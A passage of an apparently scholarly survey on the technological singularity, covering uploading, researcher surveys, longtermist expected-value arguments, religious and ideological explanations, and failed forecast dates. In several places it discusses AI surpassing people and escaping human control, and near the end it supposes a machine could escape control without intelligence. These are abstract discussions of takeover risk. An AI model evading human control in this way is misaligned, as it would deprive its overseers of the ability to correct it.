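The 2026 entry still combines two claims that Good kept separate, one about AI surpassing human intelligence and one about people losing control of it. It describes the usual argument in two steps. First, AI surpasses human intelligence and there is a sharp break, the singularity, after which its development is "out of human control and hard to predict". Second, this has terrible consequences. The entry describes Kurzweil and Amodei as optimists who accept the first step and reject the second. That doesn't fit Amodei very well. He accepts half of the first step, that AI may become far more intelligent than people, but his openness to limits on recursive self-improvement makes sense only if he thinks people could still be in control.

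Handbooks offer a little more evidence. In *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a general handbook, the chapter on ethics is by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on superintelligence. In a 2025 Cambridge handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI, the corresponding chapter is by Stefan Buijsman, Michael Klenk and Jeroen van den Hoven. Klenk also co-wrote the encyclopedia's survey of the philosophy of technology, which never mentions the singularity. As the ethics of AI has grown, such chapters have also gone to people who come to the subject from the ethics of technology.

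The encyclopedia's ethics entry suggests that the philosophy of AI is "probably outgrowing" the philosophy of technology, though it still belongs to the same larger subject. The entry also says that the older tradition of Heidegger and Günther Anders has much to say about how AI resembles earlier technologies but has trouble explaining what is new about it. Someone trained in that tradition could reply that writers on superintelligence focus on what is new about AI and have trouble explaining what it shares with earlier technologies.

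### The singularity in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers of mind have mostly discussed the singularity in connection with *uploading*, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Chalmers discusses uploading in the last part of his article because unenhanced people might have to upload themselves to keep any important role among superintelligent machines. He asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

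Whether a person would survive being uploaded to a computer seems to depend on how the transfer happens. Suppose that a machine destroys a woman's brain while scanning it and then runs a copy on a computer. Many people would say that she has died and something else has taken her place, partly because the machine could have run two copies, and she can't be both. Now suppose that surgeons replace one per cent of her brain with electronic parts each month, and that she feels no different at any stage. She seems to survive this, even though she has no biological brain left after a hundred months. Chalmers draws an argument for pessimism about survival from the first case and one for optimism from the second, and he doesn't claim to know which is right. The psychologist Susan Blackmore replied that nobody really survives from one moment to the next, which she finds liberating.

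These questions about consciousness and identity are central to the philosophy of mind, but the singularity isn't. The woman's case would be just as puzzling if engineers took five hundred years to develop the electronic parts and no machine ever improved itself. Superintelligence doesn't change the questions, but it makes them more urgent because it might make uploading available to people now alive.

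Two books reprinted Chalmers's article in 2016. One, edited by Awret, was about whether AI could out-think people, and the other was the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy: From Time Travel to Superintelligence*. According to the Australian National University's research portal, the article led philosophers of mind to take uploading and the singularity more seriously. The portal listed 427 citations of the article in August 2026.

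### What citations and surveys can tell

The article's 427 citations come to about 27 a year, which is a lot for a philosophy article. But the total doesn't distinguish philosophers from computer scientists, or supporters from critics such as Thorstad, who cites the article to reject its argument.

Surveys are also hard to interpret. Thorstad says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis and cites five surveys conducted between 2011 and 2022. He gives figures from two of them, both about human-level AI, which is only the first premise of Chalmers's argument. Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most-cited AI researchers and published the results in 2016. The median answer was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Katja Grace and colleagues carried out the other survey in 2016. The median was a 50% chance within 40 years and 90%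 within a century, though the answers varied with the wording of the question.

Both surveys predate large language models, so they now mainly record what researchers believed in the 2010s. By then, most leading AI researchers thought human-level machines were more likely than not within a working lifetime or so. The academic neglect that Chalmers described therefore can't be explained as philosophers simply following expert opinion about the subject's first premise.

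### The charge that the singularity distracts from present harms

Some critics object to the attention the singularity receives, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" while overlooking many other problems and opportunities. Thorstad opens his paper with this complaint and lists some problems for which there is better evidence, including biased decisions, systems that nobody can explain and disruption of the labour market. The AI researcher Pedro Domingos put the objection more sharply in 2015, writing that the real trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

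In the Chalmers symposium, McDermott was more worried about an environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war than about a singularity, and Dennett was more worried about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

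This is a good answer about researchers' time, at least on the modest scale that Chalmers had in mind, because a philosopher who stops working on the singularity will not necessarily study biased software instead. It is less convincing about money. Thorstad notes that the hypothesis helped persuade donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, to move funds from global health and development to preventing AI catastrophes. These causes do compete, since a donor cannot spend the same money on both malaria nets and AI safety.

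Those who favour the shift often argue from the size of the stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten thousand trillion future lives is worth ten billion lives on average, far more than the million lives that the same money might save for certain. Philosophers call the willingness to act on such calculations, however small the probability, *fanaticism*, and several recent papers ask whether it is acceptable. Chalmers's reply does not depend on fanaticism, because it uses a 1% chance, and people buy insurance against smaller risks than that. But someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can't use his argument, because it would then have to rest on the stakes alone.

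The encyclopedia's ethics entry makes a more cautious case for studying the subject. Even a philosopher with compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk might be mistaken, which justifies some discussion but doesn't settle how much. The entry also observes that people's priorities in AI ethics depend on where they live. Privacy and discrimination matter more in some societies, while superintelligence seems to preoccupy people in rich and peaceful ones. That may be a reason to be suspicious of the concern, though people who face few urgent dangers also have time to think about distant ones.

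Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what they thought such weapons lacked, and philosophers have since defined it more exactly and applied it to cars and hospitals. This work does not assume that machines will surpass people, but it examines what a person must know, and be able to do in time, to be in control of a machine that acts on its own. OpenAI's staff faced the same problem during the September incident.

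## Why the subject keeps returning

Most academic philosophers ignored the singularity until 2010, but other people kept coming back to it. Butler wrote about machines taking over in 1863, Turing in 1951, Good in 1965, Vinge in 1983 and 1993, and Kurzweil in 2005. In 2025 and 2026 the heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. An idea can last that long because it is well supported, because it meets some need in the people who hold it, or both. Some of the explanations writers have offered are compatible, since one may account for the interest of philosophers and another for that of investors. But they lead to different expectations about who will take up the idea, and when.

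### Old questions about minds

Chalmers thinks the singularity raises some of the hardest traditional questions in philosophy. To judge whether an intelligence explosion will happen, people have to decide what intelligence is and whether a machine could have it. To judge whether it would be good, they need to know how intelligence is related to value. Their own place in the world that followed may depend on whether a person can survive uploading. Philosophers have argued about such questions for centuries, so they are likely to keep returning to a subject that raises all of them.

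This fits the philosophers who responded to Chalmers in 2012, more than half of whom wrote about consciousness or identity, but it doesn't explain the timing. The same questions were as open in 1970, when Good's argument was already in print and hardly any philosopher discussed it. Vinge suggested what might have changed in a short reply printed in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*. He wrote that technology was turning ancient debates about identity and mortality into practical matters, whether or not a singularity ever happened. If so, the old questions explain how philosophers treat the subject once something else has brought it to their attention.

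### A fear that moves between technologies

Another explanation is that people fear losing control of what they make, and AI is the latest object of this fear. Ellul and Winner took the fear seriously as a response to modern life. But in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, calls it an upgraded version of the ancestral fear of monsters. *Should we be afraid of AI?* compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building, where a visitor might panic about monsters or turn on the light.

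If this is right, people should tell much the same story about quite different technologies, and they do. The crisis von Neumann described in 1955 involved nuclear weapons. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Eden compares the version of the story in films such as *Terminator* to the tale of the golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend that in some tellings turns violent.

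A fear can be old and still be reasonable, as the fear of nuclear weapons is. Fear does not explain all of the interest in the singularity, since many of Kurzweil's readers look forward to it.

### Heaven, apocalypse and uploaded minds

Religious prophecy combines hope and dread in a single story, and several scholars think writers on the singularity inherited that form. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) describe a movement that the religion scholar Robert Geraci named "Apocalyptic AI". They credit its main ideas to Moravec and Kurzweil and trace its structure to ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including the Book of Revelation.

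Geraci finds four features of apocalyptic texts such as Revelation in the modern movement he calls Apocalyptic AI. Its writers divide the world into opposed halves, such as mind and body or software and hardware. They feel alienated from the present world because biological minds learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to replace it, and people to enter that world in a new form by uploading their minds. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In Apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines supersede biological life.

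The comparison works well for Moravec and Kurzweil but poorly for Good. Good's 1965 argument contains no division of the world into opposed halves, no complaint about mortality and no promise of a new body. The religious inheritance therefore explains the hope of merging with machines better than it explains the intelligence explosion. Geraci and Robinson also report Syed Mustafa Ali's objection that Geraci's account leaves out the history of race and colonialism. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia made a related comparison with Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement whose followers hoped to free the spirit from a flawed material world.

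The philosopher Diane Proudfoot looks for a psychological cause. In her chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection, she compares the promises of Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler with those of the medieval rabbi Maimonides, who also promised a bliss that nobody living can comprehend. She draws on terror management theory, which holds that knowing about death would terrify people if they did not believe in immortality and in powerful beings who keep them safe. On this view, the singularity is a new treatment for the fear of death, based on AI and neuroscience instead of revelation.

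Proudfoot's best evidence is that Kurzweil keeps his belief after conceding a serious objection to it. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could preserve. He also admits that a copy of his pattern made while he was alive would not be him. These two claims seem to conflict, so Proudfoot calls it faith when he writes that his philosophy "remains based on patternism".

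In his reply to her chapter, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agrees about the resemblance but thinks direct borrowing is enough to explain it. Tipler later made clear that he was a devout Catholic, and even atheists grow up hearing about an afterlife. A survey could help decide between the two accounts. If the fear of death is the cause, belief in the singularity should be strongest among the people who fear death most, wherever they grew up. If people borrowed the idea, belief should be strongest where Christianity or a similar religion has shaped the culture. Neither account explains much about people who expect the singularity to kill them, since that belief offers no comfort.

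In the same book, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello ask what supports belief in the singularity, rather than what causes it. They compare it with belief in the miracles of Christianity, because both concern momentous events, remote in time, that believers have not seen. A person can support such a belief with direct observation or with a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. Someone who has neither is a *fideist*, who believes on faith. They examine Chalmers's version of Good's argument and deny that even its first premise, that people will create human-level AI, is probable.

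Their evidence dates from 2012. They wrote that a bright toddler could converse far better than any machine, and that no machine could write a program to compute an arbitrary function from its mathematical description, even a function simple enough for an introductory programming class. Vinge replied that the programming task sounded feasible with the software of the day. Language models now do both things easily, so this part of the charge no longer holds. The charge is still reasonable against the later premises, because nobody has observed whether the proportionality thesis is true of minds far above the human level.

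Believers disagree about whether the comparison with religion is an insult. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) maintains that the singularity is compatible with religious views, though not itself a religion.

### Money and ideology

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the subject to a political ideology. They criticize the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They call the movements behind this effort TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

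DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve the human race by influencing who had children. It says that racism, contempt for disabled people and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among those building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds that the paper objects to calling a system "safe" when its applications are "undefined". Engineers normally test a product against its intended use, which they can't do for a system intended for everything.

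Self-interest is a separate explanation from ideology. Floridi appeals to it in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). In 2013, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi replied that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you that it is".

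If self-interest is the main cause, talk of the singularity should come mostly from people with money in AI and should increase with investment. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 fit this well. But Butler, Turing, Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote, so self-interest explains the present volume of talk better than it explains the idea's survival. It also doesn't easily explain why some executives call for limits on their own products. A suspicious reader can reply that a warning advertises how powerful the product is, and that rules may burden smaller rivals more. But if boasts and warnings both count as evidence of self-interest, statements alone cannot test the explanation. A better test is what companies give up, for example by delaying their own training runs.

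James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who write from the left, object to the ideological explanation. In an article they discuss in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), they call the TESCREAL label conspiracy thinking that turns separate philosophies into a plot by Silicon Valley's elite. They accept that these philosophies have flaws, which they want a left-wing futurism to correct.

The dispute depends partly on which differences matter. Effective accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible, and many effective altruists want to slow it down. Torres regards their visions of the future as almost identical. That may be fair as a comparison of the worlds they hope for, but the two groups disagree sharply on whether a government should restrict AI.

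### Small chances and vast stakes

Effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often rely on an argument that holds even if a singularity is unlikely. Chalmers makes a mild form of it when he argues for studying the singularity even if the chance of one is small. On this explanation, the subject keeps returning because people can doubt the forecasts and still think it worth studying.

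Suppose, with invented figures, that a research project costs $100 million and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.9%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of one in a thousand saves eight million lives on average. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, the same $100 million would save 20,000 people, so the research looks 400 times as good. It remains the better choice as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 400,000.

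Once the argument includes people who are not yet born, it can lead to fanaticism. With ten thousand trillion future lives at stake, the research is expected to save more lives than the charity even if it lowers the chance of extinction by only a little more than two in a trillion.

Critics object that nobody can estimate such a tiny probability. A project might have a five-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction and a six-in-a-trillion chance of causing it, perhaps by drawing competitors into a race. It would then do more harm than good on average, but a donor could not learn from any evidence which probability was larger.

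Critics also object that weighing tiny probabilities of enormous losses in this way leaves people open to exploitation. Imagine that a stranger threatens to destroy 10³⁰ lives by magic unless a passer-by hands over his wallet. The passer-by thinks this is nonsense, but if he gives it even one chance in 10²⁹ of being true, the average loss from refusing is ten lives, so by this reasoning he should pay. If he hesitates, the stranger can name a larger number. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes it worth believing in God even if God probably does not exist.

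One response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but small risks add up. A person who ignores a million independent risks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, has a 63% chance of dying from at least one of them. A better response is that most people who worry about AI do not consider the probability tiny. The disagreement then returns to whether an estimate such as 1% is reasonable.

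Floridi thinks the mere possibility of superintelligence is not a reason to worry about it. He accepts that superintelligence would put people in deep trouble if it appeared, but says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He thinks it is possible only in the sense that it involves no contradiction, as it is possible that a person is a butterfly dreaming of being human. Someone who already feels unwell, by contrast, has a reason to think she could be ill tomorrow. A reply from The Next Web (2016) argues that something can still happen even if it has not happened yet, but Floridi had already accepted that superintelligence was possible. Answering him requires evidence that the chance is large enough to matter.

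The stakes also can't explain why people first become interested in the singularity. A supervolcano eruption could kill a large share of humanity, but no comparable movement has formed around that risk. The stakes better explain why people who already find the singularity credible stay interested when a forecast fails.

### The record of predicted dates

Floridi accuses believers in the singularity of leaving its date vague. He writes that they prefer a future close enough to worry about but too distant for them to be around to be proved wrong. He concludes that their view is irrefutable. He offers Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, as a model of better behaviour. Metcalfe predicted in an article that the internet would collapse in 1996 and promised to eat his words if it did not. In 1997 he put the article in a food processor and drank it.

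The charge is unfair to the best-known forecasters, who did give dates.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | By 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky: a singularity | 1996 | By 2021 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2005 | 2029 | Open |
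| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Some of these forecasters chose dates they could expect to live to see. Good died in 2009, nine years after his deadline. Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1996 and expected a singularity by his early forties. Kurzweil's date fits Floridi's suspicion better, since he would be 97 by then, though he hopes to be alive.

Both forecasts clearly failed, and neither author had worded his vaguely. Good had said that his machine was more likely than not by the end of the century, and such forecasts will sometimes be wrong. Yudkowsky had extrapolated the growth of computer speed. According to Chalmers, by 2010 Yudkowsky's article was labeled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate or the reasoning. Chalmers himself thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the main bottleneck was finding the right software.

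Vague wording is a bigger problem for the open forecasts. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, which calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative", quotes Vinge's 1993 prediction that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". It is debatable whether they had the means in 2023. A defender could say that engineers already had the basic method behind the models that were solving famous mathematical problems three years later, though a critic could reply that it is possible to have a method without knowing how far it will go. Vinge added that the human era would end "shortly after", but gave no date.

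His other forecast ends in 2030, but people may still disagree about whether it came true. Greater-than-human intelligence has arrived if it means surpassing experts in some important fields, but not if it means surpassing people at everything. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 should be easier to judge because he specified the Turing test, although people can set that test at very different levels of difficulty.

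The word "singularity" is even more flexible. In Chalmers's loose sense, it means that accelerating technology has unpredictable consequences, and by that definition Yudkowsky's forecast was already true when he made it. The executives who announced the singularity in 2025 and 2026 also benefited from this loose usage. Floridi expected vagueness to excuse endless delay, but it can also make it too easy to claim that the singularity has arrived.

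A missed date counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory predicted that date. Suppose that in 1965 someone considered two theories equally likely, one giving Good's ultraintelligent machine a 60% chance of arriving by 2000 and the other giving it 1%. When the machine did not arrive, their confidence in the first theory should have fallen from 50% to about 29%. The claim that such a machine will come eventually loses little probability, because it never included a date. Floridi is right that waiting cannot refute a claim of that kind.

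Evidence other than failed deadlines can still count against the view. Thorstad, for example, attacks its assumptions about growth. Floridi argues that growth which looks exponential often levels off, and he borrows a joke from The Economist about turkeys to illustrate this. Their average weight rose from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, and if that continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. This is a good reason for doubt, but Floridi could not offer it if the view were really irrefutable.

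### New results in AI

People may also return to the singularity because new advances in AI keep giving them reasons to. If so, interest should rise after breakthroughs and fall when progress stalls, and much of the history fits this pattern. Good wrote during the optimism of the 1960s, and his argument attracted little notice in the following decades, when AI repeatedly disappointed its funders. The physicist Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk voiced alarm in the mid-2010s, after neural networks had begun to improve quickly.

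The explanation that the subject returns when AI makes progress fits Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book less well, because neither followed a great success in AI. Both writers' arguments relied heavily on the growth of computing power, which continued even when AI research was out of favour. The explanation works for them only if "progress" includes faster computers.

AI progress differs from the other causes because it is evidence about whether the idea is true. People would fear death, inherit religious stories and own shares in technology companies even if no machine ever improved. But if Good's mechanism is at all realistic, machines should take over parts of AI research before any intelligence explosion, and they have begun to do so. Someone who took up the subject in 2026 because of this progress was responding to evidence, even if she overestimated its strength.

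### Floridi's two churches

Floridi describes the debate as a quarrel between two faiths. Members of the "Church of Singularitarians" believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. Members of the "Church of AItheists" believe there is nothing to discuss, because computers only manipulate symbols and therefore cannot think. When a machine succeeds at something, they point to something else that machines cannot do. Floridi associates the second view with John Searle, who had accused him of belonging to the first church.

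Floridi writes that real machine intelligence is not logically impossible but is "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it. Machines nevertheless do more and more tasks better than people, just as a dishwasher washes dishes better without being clever. This is partly because people have rebuilt their surroundings to suit the machines. Floridi thinks the growing ability of machines changes how people see themselves as deeply as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did. He locates the danger in human misuse, or "Humanity At Large" (H.A.L.), rather than in HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*.

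Floridi argued that people could not build intelligent machines partly because they understood so little about their own intelligence, but machine learning turned out not to need that understanding. He also offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, before July 2018. None did, but later chatbots were far better at conversation than any program he had judged.

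Floridi can reply that these systems act successfully but still lack intelligence, which remains his position in *Ultraintelligent Machines*. He adds there that it is also a mistake to deny that AI has revolutionised agency, the capacity to act. This reply may preserve his view of the mind, but it weakens his reassurance about control, because a machine that acts successfully without intelligence could also escape control without it.

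### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Several of these explanations can lead people into the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false from where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream was not evidence for the structure, but later experiments showed that benzene does have it. Similarly, machines may surpass people in 2029 even if Kurzweil took the form of his prediction from the Book of Revelation. Proudfoot avoids the fallacy by noting that her account of death anxiety no more falsifies the singularity than it falsifies the claims of religion.

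The origin of a belief can still affect whether it is *justified*. Suppose a woman believes it is noon from looking at a clock, then learns that the clock stopped last week. It may well be noon, but she needs another reason to think so. Likewise, someone who expects a singularity only because he fears death should give up his confidence until he finds better grounds. This problem does not affect a person who relies on Good's argument, because anyone can examine its premises without knowing what Good hoped or feared.

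Suspicion about motives has most force when people ask others to trust their judgement, as executives do when they announce a date without showing the evidence, and least against an argument set out in full. Critics' motives can be questioned too. Michael Anissimov, who replied to Bringsjord and his colleagues, suspected that many sceptics start from the feeling that humans are special and then look for arguments to support it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's own position to religion, arguing that their attack on millenarian thinking echoes twentieth-century disputes about Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age. If religious ancestry were enough to refute their view, it would also refute Kurzweil's.

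A likely bias shows readers what to check. When a forecaster would benefit from an early date, readers can ask whether the evidence fits a later one equally well. When a company's staff estimate how much AI speeds up their work, outsiders can look for measurements that don't depend on the staff's opinion, as METR did at Anthropic. When a sceptic says that machines will never do something, readers can check what else the sceptic had ruled out ten years earlier.

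Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they share biases. Ten forecasters who reach the same date independently provide ten pieces of evidence, but if they have all read the same book and own shares in the same company, their agreement may be worth little more than a single forecast.
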